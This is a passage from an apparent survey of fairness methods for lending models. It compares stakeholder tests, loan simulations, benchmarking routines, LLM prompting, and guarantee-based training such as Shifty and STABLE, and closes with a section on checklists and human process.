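In all these designs, the person running the test decides which problems to look for. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt et al., 2022) proposes sharing that decision with activists, journalists, ethics teams, expert witnesses and individuals. Each of them collects examples that reflect their interests and sets a minimum score for the model. A model counts as fair only with respect to a particular collection of these tests, and only if it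 passes all of them. The paper therefore recommends asking, for every claim of fairness, which examples were used and who collected them.

For example, a community group might collect the cases of 50 people with short credit histories who repaid their loans, and require the model to approve at least 40 of them. The model in the earlier example, which approved only 30% of such people, would almost certainly fail. The group doesn't need to know anyone's sensitive attribute or have a theory of how the lender's data became biased.

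A lender could pass this test by approving everyone, so the collection needs other tests too. A debt charity might contribute cases of people harmed by loans they could not repay. Lopez-Paz and colleagues expect the interests behind these tests to conflict, and they want the results to start a discussion about whether to improve the model, limit its use or abandon it. They also suggest keeping some tests secret from the developers, who could otherwise train the model on the answers. To make providers accountable, they propose that providers sign their predictions cryptographically.

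The strength of this approach is that it can use real cases that no simulation designer thought of. For example, Lopez-Paz and colleagues list the failure of a camera that wrongly warned that Asian people had blinked. Photographs of Asian people with their eyes open would have revealed the problem, but a grid of group and outcome shares would not have led a designer to take them.

However, the tests are expensive to collect, and a small test can easily give the wrong answer. A model that approves 80% of all such repayers would pass the community group's test about 58% of the time, and a model that approves 70% would still pass about 8% of the time. Lopez-Paz and colleagues allow tests with a single example, but that makes sense only for mistakes that are unacceptable even once, such as attaching a non-human label to a photograph of a person. A failed test also doesn't identify the cause,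 whereas the sandbox's user knows which bias produced the failure.

### Simulating how bias arises

Inácio and colleagues take the opposite approach and simulate the society that produces the data. Their loan simulation is an agent-based model, in which many individuals follow simple rules. People in group A start with wealth between 50 and 89, and people in group B start with between 30 and 59. Group A's members are also more likely to have a job, a car and a house. Education and wealth determine a person's "trust", and people with enough trust can join a network whose members sometimes transfer money to each other. Fewer people from group B qualify, so the group benefits less from the transfers.

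The resulting bias is spread across many related features, as it often is in real data. Even when Inácio and colleagues made the groups equal in size and did not adjust anyone's loan score, the trained model had a lower true positive rate for group B. Deleting records from a finished dataset would not reproduce this process.

But their experiments lack the sandbox's main advantage. The models learn to predict the simulated lender's decision, including any prejudice, with 5% of labels reversed at random. A model that copied the prejudice perfectly would therefore look accurate. This affects one of their main results, that exponentiated gradient with an equalized odds constraint had the best predictive performance in 14 of 16 scenarios when models learned from all the data at once. The simulation calculates each score before adding the prejudice, so a future version could use that score to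 produce a fairer reference label.

Inácio and colleagues also tested models that learn continuously, in batches of 100 applicants. AIF360's reweighing needs counts from the whole dataset, so they wrote a substitute that uses running averages. The substitute never ranked first or second for fairness, a worse result than AIF360's version achieved with all the data available at once.

### How the designs compare

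Akpinar and colleagues posted the code for their experiments at anonymous web addresses and described the sandbox as ready only for teaching and research. They planned to add AIF360's algorithms and a visual interface. RensselaerIDEA's *FairnessAuditor*, a public repository at the university where Bhanot did his doctorate, is mostly R code and notebooks and has no published release. A team that wanted to use any of these designs with AIF360 or Fairlearn would probably have to do some of the programming itself.

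| Design | What changes | Who chooses the change | What counts as the truth | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Training records, features and labels | The user | Labels from before the corruption | Research prototype |
| Fairness Auditor | Mix of groups and outcomes, in training and test data | The user, on a grid | Labels in the original data | Public repository, no release |
| Adversarial Auditor | Mix of groups and outcomes, in test data | A search algorithm | Labels in the original data | None listed in the paper |
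| Stakeholder tests | The test examples | Anyone with an interest in the model | Labels supplied with each test | Implementation guidelines |
| Loan simulation | Group shares and loan scores | The user | The simulated lender's decisions | Online, for this simulation |

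## The case for routines that compare algorithms on equal terms

A stress test can show a lender where one algorithm fails, but the lender still has to choose among the many algorithms in AIF360 and Fairlearn. Running several is easy, but the comparison can easily be misleading. One algorithm might look better only because it had an easier test set, a better underlying model or more careful tuning.

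Sharma and colleagues want the toolkits to include the comparison routines from *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018). Friedler and colleagues thought that so few organisations had deployed fairness algorithms mainly because the algorithms were hard to compare.

### Friedler and colleagues' benchmark

Researchers had often written a single program to prepare a dataset and run an algorithm on it, which made it hard to test a second algorithm on the same data. Friedler and colleagues separated these steps in a benchmark that prepares each dataset, gives every algorithm the same random splits, and calculates every metric on the results.

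"A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning" compared four ordinary classifiers with four fairness algorithms. These included prejudice remover and disparate impact remover, a pre-processing method that adjusts each feature until its distribution is the same in every group. The five datasets were Adult, German Credit, two versions of the COMPAS data, and Ricci, which holds the promotion exam results of 118 firefighters from a US Supreme Court case. Each algorithm ran on ten random splits, with two thirds of the records for training and one third for testing.

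No algorithm was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and the results of a single algorithm varied widely from one train-test split to another. On Adult, one method seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and fairness for men and women, but its fairness varied so much that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a worse choice than it looked. Some of this variation comes from small test sets. The test set for Ricci, a third of the data, has 39 people, so changing one decision moves accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

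Data preparation also affected the results. Some algorithms can handle several racial groups, while others need two categories, such as "White" and "not White". An SVM trained on data processed by the disparate impact remover was consistently more accurate with two categories, though its fairness changed less. Two papers could therefore report different accuracy for the same algorithm on the same dataset just because they coded race differently.

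Friedler and colleagues also found that most metrics fell into two clusters, one related to approval rates and the other to error rates. They suggest that one metric of approval rates, plus the error rates for each group, is enough for most comparisons. This is sensible for comparing algorithms on one dataset but would be risky for monitoring a deployed model, because metrics that agree on one population can disagree when base rates change.

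### What a sound comparison needs

Later studies have added to these recommendations. Together they suggest the following procedure:

1. Prepare the data once, and give every algorithm the same features, group definitions and splits.
2. Keep a test set that plays no part in training, tuning or choosing a model.
3. Tune every algorithm, including the ordinary model without a fairness method, with the same number of attempts.
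4. Repeat the whole process on several splits and report the spread.
5. Compare accuracy at the same level of disparity, using a curve instead of a single point.

Shared splits make small differences easier to detect. Suppose the lender measures the true positive gap of two algorithms on five splits:

| Split | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm X | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.094 |
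| Algorithm Y | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.116 |
| Difference | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.022 |

The means differ by only 0.022, while each algorithm's gap varies by more than 0.10 across splits. If the two had run on different splits, the difference could easily be luck. But they ran on the same splits, and X has the smaller gap on every one. The evidence is still weaker than five independent comparisons would provide, because the splits share most of their records.

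Tuning the ordinary model matters because a poorly tuned baseline makes any new method look good. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, criticise two earlier benchmarks for tuning too little. They used more than 10,000 hours of processor time to tune an ordinary model and about a dozen alternatives on seven image datasets. Most of the fairness methods did not reliably beat the tuned ordinary model.

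The most dependable alternative was RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images and was not designed for fairness. It improved performance for both groups on all seven test sets, but the gap between the groups grew on five because the better-served group gained more. On those five, a lender that looked only at gaps would have rejected a model that performed better for both groups.

The same study shows why the test set must not be used to choose a method's settings. Tan and colleagues used seven validation sets to choose the settings for a method called DFR. It improved results for both groups on all seven validation sets, but on only two of the seven test sets.

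A curve is necessary because most algorithms have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. Some studies reduce it to one number, the hypervolume, which *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) defines as the area that the frontier covers relative to a reference point. The choice of reference point can change which algorithm scores higher. Suppose one algorithm offers the lender two models, one with 78% of decisions correct and a gap of 0.20, the other with 76% and 0.05, while a second algorithm offers a single model with 77% and 0.10. If the reference point is 70% accuracy and a gap of 0.30, the first algorithm scores higher, at 0.017 against 0.014. If it is 76% and 0.25, the second scores higher, at 0.0015 against 0.0010. The curve itself is more useful to a lender that already knows how large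 a gap it can accept.

### Unprocessing

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues proposed a post-processing method that sets a separate threshold for each group, and it became the standard baseline for new algorithms. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Cruz and Hardt argue that two common errors made the method look worse than it was. Hardt has a stake in the conclusion because he helped invent the method, but he and Cruz published their code and detailed results.

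The first error is to compare methods at different levels of fairness. Researchers usually apply post-processing so that error rates match exactly, while most competing methods leave a small gap. For the loan model from the first audit, post-processing that uses only the model's yes-or-no decisions reduces accuracy from 78.0% to 73.4% when it enforces exact equalized odds. If the lender allows a gap of 0.10, it only has to refuse a random eighth of the group A applicants whom the model approved.

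| | Largest error-rate gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 | 78.0% |
| Post-processing, exact | 0 | 73.4% |
| Post-processing, gap of up to 0.10 | 0.10 | 75.8% |
| Hypothetical rival | 0.10 | 75.0% |

The rival looks more accurate than exact post-processing but is worse than post-processing with the same gap. Cruz and Hardt therefore replace exact equality with a limit r on the difference between any two groups a and b:

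P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = b) ≤ r, for y = 0 and y = 1

The most accurate solution for each r is still a linear program. Solving it for a range of values gives the whole curve.

The second error is to compare methods that use different underlying models. If the rival method uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and the baseline uses logistic regression, the rival might perform better because its model produces better scores, not because its fairness method is better. Unprocessing removes this advantage by taking the scores of a model trained for fairness and setting a threshold for each group that minimizes errors, with no fairness requirement. The result shows how accurate the model's scores would be without the constraint, so the lender can compare it directly with an ordinary model and then post-process whichever model has the better scores.

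An ordinary model changes little under this treatment. If its scores are calibrated in every group, the best threshold is the same for all of them:

threshold = cost of a wrong approval / (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong refusal)

This is 0.5 if a default costs the lender as much as turning away a good borrower, and 0.8 if it costs four times as much.

Cruz and Hardt tested the idea on five prediction tasks from a US census survey, each with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people in four racial groups. They combined four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods, including Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient, grid search and CorrelationRemover. This gave 20 algorithms, counting the ordinary models, and they trained each with 50 random settings. For every task, they unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data, picked the most accurate one regardless of fairness, and post-processed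 it for each value of r in steps of 0.01.

On the test data, the curve from that one model matched or beat all 1,000 models in every task, within 95% confidence intervals. The pattern held when they used only the two largest groups and when they used data from a medical survey. In total, they trained 11,000 models in 11 scenarios.

The other methods are still useful. In three of the five main tasks, the model with the best scores used CorrelationRemover or grid search. These methods improved the scores, and setting thresholds then met the fairness requirement.

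The finding also has a theoretical basis, which makes it more likely to hold elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, post-processing them is close to the best way of achieving equalized odds. Other researchers have constructed exceptions, but none appeared among the 11,000 models. Gradient boosting probably gets close to the best possible scores on large tables of data, but it might not on a small dataset. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. The confidence intervals were wide on the medical survey, which had about 49,000 people.

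A lender must also know each applicant's group and be legally able to use it. Otherwise the result is of little help, and the lender has to compare the remaining methods. The experiments also assume correct labels. When Sharma and colleagues injected bias, group thresholds often increased errors, though some of that increase may come from enforcing exact equality. Cruz and Hardt released a package, error-parity, that lets users choose how large a gap between groups to allow.

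### Tools that run the comparison

Friedler and colleagues' benchmark is available as a Python package, and one command runs all its algorithms on all its datasets. But the instructions are not yet fully updated for the installable version, according to the package's PyPI page, *Fairness-aware machine learning*.

*Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the two main toolkits most directly. It says that neither AIF360 nor Fairlearn has a defined pipeline for experiments, so users need other packages to split data and tune models. It also says that the toolkits' parts don't all work the same way. AIF360's disparate impact remover, for example, lacks most of the commands it should share with the other algorithms.

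Their own toolkit is built around an "experiment", for which the user lists the datasets, methods and range of settings in a configuration file. The software then splits the data, tunes each method, stores the models and audits the results. One plot shows every trained model and marks the Pareto frontier, and another compares methods with confidence intervals. The 2024 version had 15 methods and 11 datasets.

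The criticism is fair, but a competent programmer can do the splitting and tuning with scikit-learn. A built-in routine would help mainly because people tend to use defaults. If the standard command tuned the baseline and repeated the splits, fewer teams would skip those steps.

More specialised tools have followed. FairPrep, from *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), trains the same model on a dataset before and after pre-processing, which isolates the effect of the data change. *FairSelect* tests methods separately and in combination. It covers 12 techniques across the three stages and seven types of model.

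Biases can enter at different stages, which is a reason to combine methods. *Cascaded Debiasing* (2022) used AIF360 to test combinations on four datasets. According to *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), which summarises the study, the 60 combinations were fairer but less accurate on average than single methods. Adding another method did not always help, and privileged groups often fared worse.

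On *FairSelect*'s synthetic data, single techniques reduced the equalized odds gap by 0.018 on average and combinations by 0.033. The test on real data, a much harder one, was to predict strokes within two years among patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The models were trained on 8,777 patients in six US states and tested on 2,383 later patients in five other states, where a larger share of patients were Black.

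| Stroke prediction | Single techniques | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reduced the equalized odds gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Average change in the gap | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Average change in accuracy | −0.015 | −0.026 |

Most attempts to narrow the gap widened it, and combinations widened it more. The best combination, however, reduced a random forest's gap from 0.063 to 0.014 with little loss of accuracy. The choice of model made a larger difference. Without any fairness technique, the random forest's gap was 0.063 and LightGBM's was 0.360, although the random forest ranked patients by risk almost as well as LightGBM, which ranked them best. A lender or hospital that compared only fairness algorithms on a single model would miss this difference.

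The individual figures warrant caution. *FairSelect* reports a baseline gap of 0.174 for the SVM in one place, but the improvement it reports elsewhere implies a gap of 0.500. The study also used one fixed test set, so it cannot show how much the results would vary with other patients.

### Language models as a rival method

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares conventional methods with a newer approach in which a large language model makes the decision. The prompt describes a person's features in words and includes 16 solved examples from the training data. Researchers try to reduce bias through their choice of examples, for instance by taking half from the disadvantaged group.

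The study tested eight conventional methods and eight prompting methods on six tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a credit card dataset, with three random splits per task. The conventional methods ran on four types of model, and the prompting methods used GPT-4o-mini. On average, the conventional methods had 60% smaller equal opportunity gaps and 11% higher accuracy. They were significantly better in 13 of 18 fairness comparisons and 20 of 24 performance comparisons.

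One task accounts for much of the fairness result. On COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute, the average gap was 0.49 for the prompting methods and 0.09 for the conventional ones. Without that task, the conventional methods' advantage falls from 60% to about 35%. The averages also include weak methods of both kinds. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the best prompting method matched the smallest gap among the conventional methods, 0.028, but was right 82% of the time rather than 85%.

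GPT-4o-mini was an old, cheap model by then, so Li and colleagues repeated the Adult tasks with four stronger ones, including GPT-5. The conventional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons, though newer models could change this. The comparison was unequal in one respect, because the conventional methods learned from the full training set while the language models saw only 16 examples. Retraining language models on all the data improved the results, but the retrained models were never significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

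Earlier papers had reported better results for prompting, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. When they switched from balanced samples of 512 people to random ones, the demographic parity gap rose by 138% and the equal opportunity gap by 50%.

The first increase is plausible, since approval rates depend on base rates. The second may be partly an artefact of small samples, since the true equal opportunity gap should not depend on how many people deserve the favourable decision. A random sample of 512 people from Adult has only about 19 women with high incomes, while a balanced sample has 128. Even if a model had a true positive rate of 60% for both sexes, chance would produce an average measured gap of about 0.10 in the random samples and 0.05 in the balanced ones. Random samples are more realistic, but they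 need to be much larger.

### How far a published ranking carries

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) provide the best test of whether a lender could skip all this work and use the winner of someone else's benchmark. They collected 44 datasets and combined them with different sensitive attributes to make 136 scenarios. In each scenario, they ran seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression on five random splits, producing 5,440 models in total.

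Some methods tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably between scenarios, and none was consistently best. Many methods changed the metrics by no more than 0.01. How well a method worked depended partly on how easily the other features reveal a person's group, which differs between datasets. Grid search tended to do well, but it was one of the least stable methods under the bias that Sharma and colleagues injected.

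The best algorithm can also depend on the fairness metric. In *FairRF* (2026), reweighing with logistic regression gave the best trade-offs for demographic parity, while equalized odds post-processing with random forests gave the best trade-offs for average odds. No method was clearly best for equal opportunity.

Results on some popular benchmark datasets are also poor evidence about anything beyond those datasets. Cruz and Hardt refused to use COMPAS because of measurement problems. They also refused to use German Credit because it is small, dates from the 1970s and is coded in a way that makes it impossible to determine people's sex accurately. Friedler and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues both used German Credit to compare men and women, so those results deserve little weight.

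Published rankings can still help a lender draw up a shortlist. Post-processing a well-tuned model belongs on that list wherever the law allows it, because both a theorem and many experiments support it. The lender would do better to make the final choice by comparing methods on its own data. With 1,000 applicants, the results may vary too much to separate the best few methods, and the lender could then reasonably choose the simplest.

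Comparing algorithms on equal terms does not help if the labels are wrong, because the algorithm that best reproduces the errors will score highest. Repeating the comparison at each level of injected bias would address this, but it would take many more training runs. Five algorithms with 50 settings each on ten splits need 2,500 runs, and Sharma and colleagues' full grid of 110 bias settings would raise that to 275,000. A lender could reduce the number by tuning once and testing only the biases it thinks likely.

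## The case for guarantees built into training

Even a lender that ran all 275,000 tests could later serve a population that none of the tests covered. Some researchers would rather train the model to stay fair across a range of populations that the lender states in advance. The lender would then not need to search for failures inside that range. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a family of algorithms called Shifty, designed for this purpose.

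### How Shifty works

Shifty handles changes in a population's makeup. The user picks an attribute, such as length of credit history, and gives either the exact future share of people in each category or a range for it. Shifty assumes that the mix of people within each category stays the same.

This attribute can differ from the one that defines the groups, and usually it has to for the shift to matter. If only the shares of groups A and B change, the gap between them stays where it was. But suppose the mix of credit histories changes, and the loan model treats creditworthy applicants like this:

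| Creditworthy applicants approved | Long history | Short history |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 180 of 200 | 60 of 100 |
| Group B | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.60, as in the first audit. Suppose half the applicants in every category would repay, which means 40% of all applicants have short histories. If that share rose to 70%, each short-history record would count as 1.75 applicants and each long-history record as 0.5. The rates would fall to 0.71 and 0.43, and the gap would widen from 0.20 to 0.28.

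Shifty guards against this in four steps:

1. It divides the data at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, it searches for a candidate, an accurate model that looks likely to pass the check in the next step.
3. On the second part, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unfairness, using the shares within the allowed range that make the bound highest.
4. If that bound is within the user's limit, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

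The two parts have to be separate because a model chosen for looking fair on some records will usually look fairer on those records than it really is. For a fairness limit ε and a failure probability δ, the guarantee is

P(Shifty returns a model whose gap exceeds ε for some allowed shares) ≤ δ

The probability in Shifty's guarantee refers to the random draw of the training data, and "No Solution Found" counts as a success, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If δ is 0.05 and Shifty returns a model for only a tenth of possible datasets, half of those models could be unfair without breaking the guarantee.

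With a small dataset, the result can easily be "No Solution Found". Suppose the lender has 1,000 records, keeps half for the check and sets a limit of 0.10 on the true positive gap. The check then has 150 creditworthy applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Even if the candidate model approved 80% of both groups, whatever their credit history, a standard approximation would put the upper bound on the gap at about 0.10. The bound would rise to about 0.12 if the short-history share could reach 70%, because the reweighted estimate depends on fewer people. With four times as many records, both bounds would halve and the same model would pass.

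### What happened when others ran Shifty

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult dataset and on records of Brazilian university students. They claimed that it reliably kept to its fairness limits and, given enough data, lost no accuracy. Their paper gave the results only as graphs. Two other teams reran the experiments in 2023.

Both teams confirmed the fairness guarantee but disagreed about its effect on accuracy. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, could not verify that Shifty loses no accuracy. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, added another dataset and another type of classifier. In the summary in their code repository, *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, they report that Shifty never returned an unfair model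 and was about 3% less accurate than the other fairness algorithms. They did not find enough evidence that more training data prevents "No Solution Found". More data narrows the confidence bound, but it can't prevent that result if the candidate's true gap is over the limit.

Rerunning the original experiments took Buchner and colleagues 80 hours. Shifty's check should work with any type of model, but the original code has only one search method. That method doesn't use the gradients that usually guide training, so it needs more time and data. The rival algorithms used different classifiers and search methods, so some of the difference in accuracy might not be due to the guarantee.

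### Keeping the approval rate steady

A small gap in approval rates between groups doesn't determine the overall approval rate. Taturyan and colleagues propose a method, STABLE, that also keeps the overall rate close to a target as the mix of groups changes. A second version does the same for the overall true positive rate as each group's share of the creditworthy applicants changes.

Write Φ(h; π) for the approval rate of model h when group B makes up a share π of applicants. STABLE limits the average squared distance from the target across a range of mixes, which splits into two parts:

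E[(Φ(h; π) − t)²] = Var[Φ(h; π)] + (E[Φ(h; π)] − t)²

The variance is large when the groups' approval rates differ, and the other term is large when the average rate is far from the target t. The loan model's approval rate falls from 0.50 when no applicants are from group B to 0.35 when all of them are. If every mix is equally likely and t is 0.44, the rate measured at the audit, the two terms are 0.0019 and 0.0002. A model that approved 35% of both groups would have terms of 0 and 0.0081. It would satisfy demographic parity, but the sum of its terms would be about four times as large, so the constraint discourages a lender from closing a gap by refusing more people.

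To find a suitable model, STABLE trains 30 logistic regressions, each on data reweighted to a different group mix, and blends their scores. If r_k is the loss of model k and α_k its weight in the blend, it solves

minimise Σ α_k r_k subject to (1/m) Σ (Φ(h_α; π_j) − t)² ≤ c

where the second sum runs over m = 60 group mixes. This is a second-order cone program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently. The blend can also include a model that approves everyone and one that approves nobody. Together these can give every applicant the same score t, so there is always a solution, though not always a useful one.

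With unlimited data, the approval rate for any mix π′ in the range would differ from t by at most

√c × (1 + |π′ − E[π]| / SD[π])

where SD is the standard deviation. If every mix in the range is equally likely, this is never more than 2.73√c. Real samples add further error terms. The limit also applies to average scores, so it carries over to loans only if the lender uses each score as a probability of approval.

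Taturyan and colleagues compared STABLE with other methods on a US census survey. They trained models on 80,000 Californians to predict who had a high income, then tested them in 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents were White. Every method in the table except the plain model had a fairness tolerance of 0.01. The last column shows how far the rate of favourable predictions was from the target in the worst state.

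| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 75.1% | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 76.0% | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Post-processing | 75.3% | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.006 | 0.403 |

STABLE stayed closest to the target and was also the most accurate. But the comparison favours it, because no other method aims at t, and Taturyan and colleagues chose some of STABLE's settings to minimise the distance from t. Even so, STABLE's parity gap was five times the tolerance. The states differ in more than their racial mix, so the theory does not cover them.

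Only Shifty kept the gap below 0.01. But its rate of favourable predictions was 40 percentage points from the target and its accuracy was low, as one would expect from a model that predicts a high income for almost nobody. On Adult, Shifty was up to 30 percentage points less accurate than the plain model. At some tolerances on Adult and COMPAS, up to half of the ten runs returned no solution, and the averages exclude those runs. Agafonov and colleagues found a much smaller loss of accuracy. The difference may come partly from the tolerances, which were as strict as 0.005 in the later study.

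On the Adult dataset, STABLE lost more accuracy than the other methods when Taturyan and colleagues required a very small demographic parity gap.

### Adjusting to new base rates

Neither a range of credit histories nor a range of group mixes would protect demographic parity in the earlier case where a large employer closes and only group B's base rate falls. Equalized odds would carry over without help if, as Asiaee and Aryan assume, repayers and defaulters in each group keep the same features. Predictive parity usually would not, because the share of approved borrowers who repay also depends on the base rate π:

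π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

This is why the share fell from 0.86 to 0.67 in group B. For a lender that has to meet demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose TAP-GPPS, a post-processing method that adapts the model once new applicants arrive, using their features and groups but not their repayment records.

1. **Estimate the new base rates.** One option is to turn the approval-rate formula around, so that π = (approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). After the employer closes, the lender sees that its model approves 22.5% of group B, which gives (0.225 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.25.
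2. **Correct the scores.** Group B's odds of repaying have fallen from 1 to 1/3, so the method divides each applicant's odds by three. A 60% chance of repaying (odds of 1.5) becomes a 33% chance (odds of 0.5).
3. **Set new thresholds.** For each of many possible approval rates, the method finds the threshold in each group that produces that rate. It then chooses the rate with the lowest estimated error.

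Estimating the error rate also requires no new labels. For the loan model's original decisions in group B, the estimate is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.175, which matches the earlier example, where 82.5% of decisions were correct.

Asiaee and Aryan tested the method on synthetic data in which the two groups' base rates, 0.30 and 0.50, swapped. The method cut the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020, while accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%. The equalized odds gap, here the sum of the two error-rate gaps, rose from 0.03 to about 0.15. Roughly 500 new people per group were enough to bring the parity gap below 0.05.

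Most of the improvement came from the new thresholds, which gave a gap of 0.023 without the score correction. The correction doesn't change the order of applicants within a group, so at any given approval rate the same people get loans with or without it. It is mainly useful for estimating errors and choosing the overall approval rate.

On the Adult dataset, the loss in accuracy was larger when the new base rates were further apart. It was 0.5 percentage points when they were 0.20 and 0.25, and 2.5 points when they were 0.15 and 0.40.

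The method can mislead a lender if the features of repayers change as well. In the earlier covariate shift, an influx of applicants with short credit histories lowered group B's true positive rate to 0.45 but left its base rate at 0.50. If the false positive rate is still 0.10, the model approves 27.5% of the group, and the formula gives a base rate of 0.35. The lender would wrongly conclude that group B had become a worse risk, when the model was failing to recognise more of its good applicants.

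### Combining guarantees with tests

The best argument for a guarantee is that it covers every population in the stated range, including those that nobody thought to test. Suppose the lender can accept a gap in true positive rates of up to 0.25. If it tested the loan model with short-history shares of 40% and 50%, it would find gaps of 0.20 and 0.23 and might approve the model. With a range that extended to 70%, Shifty would have to account for the gap of 0.28 at that share, which is above the lender's limit. But if the lender set the range to end at 50%, Shifty might return the same model, provided it had enough data.

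A much broader guarantee is hard to make useful. Distributionally robust optimisation, for example, protects against every population within a chosen statistical distance of the training data. Taturyan and colleagues point out that a distance large enough to include big changes in group shares also includes populations with arbitrary changes in features and labels. The worst of these is so bad that the resulting limit is of little use for judging the shifts a lender expects.

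Wrong labels can also invalidate a guarantee, even without any shift. The loan model refuses 80 of group B's 200 creditworthy applicants. If the file lists 50 of those 80 as defaulters, the true positive rate in group B appears to be 120/150, or 0.80, the same as in group A. Shifty's check uses records from the same file, so it would miss the real gap of 0.20. The lender could at least inject label errors into the training data to learn how sensitive its algorithm is to them.

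The two approaches overlap, because Shifty's final check is itself a stress test, with an allowance for sampling error and a rule against releasing a model that fails. A toolkit could apply the same check to a model from any algorithm, as long as the user kept the check data out of training and model selection. This would be simpler than adopting Shifty's whole training procedure, and it would account for sampling error, which existing stress tests often don't do.

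Tests would still be needed for shifts outside the range and for results the guarantee doesn't cover, such as accuracy and the number of people approved. In the census experiment, Shifty would have looked like the best method if judged by the fairness gap alone. Tests can also expose programming errors, which matter because the proof holds only if the program implements the algorithm correctly. Buchner and colleagues found Shifty's code hard to verify, and some of its settings differed from those in the original paper.

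Both approaches also depend on someone choosing plausible shifts. A narrow range of shifts leaves out likely populations, while a wide one can reduce accuracy or leave the lender with no model. The lender may find little sign in past loan records that a large employer is about to close or that a new branch will attract younger applicants. The lender has to ask loan officers and local residents, who might know about such changes.

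## The case for checklists and human process

Some researchers think that work involving no code, such as asking loan officers and local residents what they expect, does more for fairness than another software routine would. They also recommend checklists. The one in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) lists matters for a team to discuss as it plans, builds and runs a system, whereas Sharma and colleagues' checklist is a set of technical tests to run on a fairness algorithm before deployment. A model could pass all of those tests even if nobody had discussed whether the lender should be using it.

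### Harms that more code may miss

Stress tests score a model against labels that the tester assumes are correct. In the previous section, 50 mislabelled repayers in group B hid a gap of 0.20 in true positive rates. Choosing the wrong target could hide the same gap even if every record were accurate. Suppose the lender counts anyone who misses a payment date as a defaulter. Those 50 people would then count as defaulters if irregular wages sometimes made them pay late, even though they always repaid in full.

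*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) traces harms like this to a mismatch between a concept, such as creditworthiness, and the way an organisation measures it. The paper recommends that developers check "construct validity", which is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to. The *Fairness in Machine Learning* page of Fairlearn's user guide explains several such checks, including comparing the measure with another that people already trust. The lender could compare missed payment dates with the money it eventually lost. If the two disagreed more often for group B, the fault would be in the target, and no mitigation algorithm would fix it.

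A model can also change how people work. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes five traps for designers who reduce a social problem to inputs and outputs. Fairlearn's guide illustrates one of them with a bank whose loan officers talk to clients, suggest plans that suit them and consult colleagues. Once a model gives the officers a score, they may stop doing so. Applicants would lose that advice even if approval rates stayed the same in every group.

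Who the developers consult matters too. Madaio and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tests a predictive policing system with the police but never speaks to the communities where officers will use it. If that researcher then designed a stress test, it would probably reflect the concerns of the police.

Fairlearn's maintainers accept much of this argument. The project's home page describes fairness as sociotechnical, meaning that both society and technology affect who a system harms and how. The guide defines unfairness by its effects on people, whatever the cause, and avoids describing what the library does as "debiasing". It also attributes the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds to different ideas of fairness, a disagreement that mathematics cannot settle. Weerts and colleagues describe the learning resources that accompany the code as a response to these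 problems.

The people who favour discussion often also write the code. Michael Madaio has been a Fairlearn maintainer, and Hanna Wallach worked on both the reductions method and the 2020 checklist. They make a strong case for discussing what a model predicts and how it is used, which bias injection does not examine. But their case against stress tests is weak, because the lender cannot learn from a discussion which algorithm works best when records are missing.

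### What practitioners wanted and feared

Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who were building 37 products, services or consulting projects. They began with 14 interviews and drafted a checklist from earlier examples and research. They revised it over two rounds of workshops with 38 people, who marked items that would be especially easy or difficult and suggested changes. In the second round, participants also reacted to storyboards of how a team might use the checklist, and drew their own.

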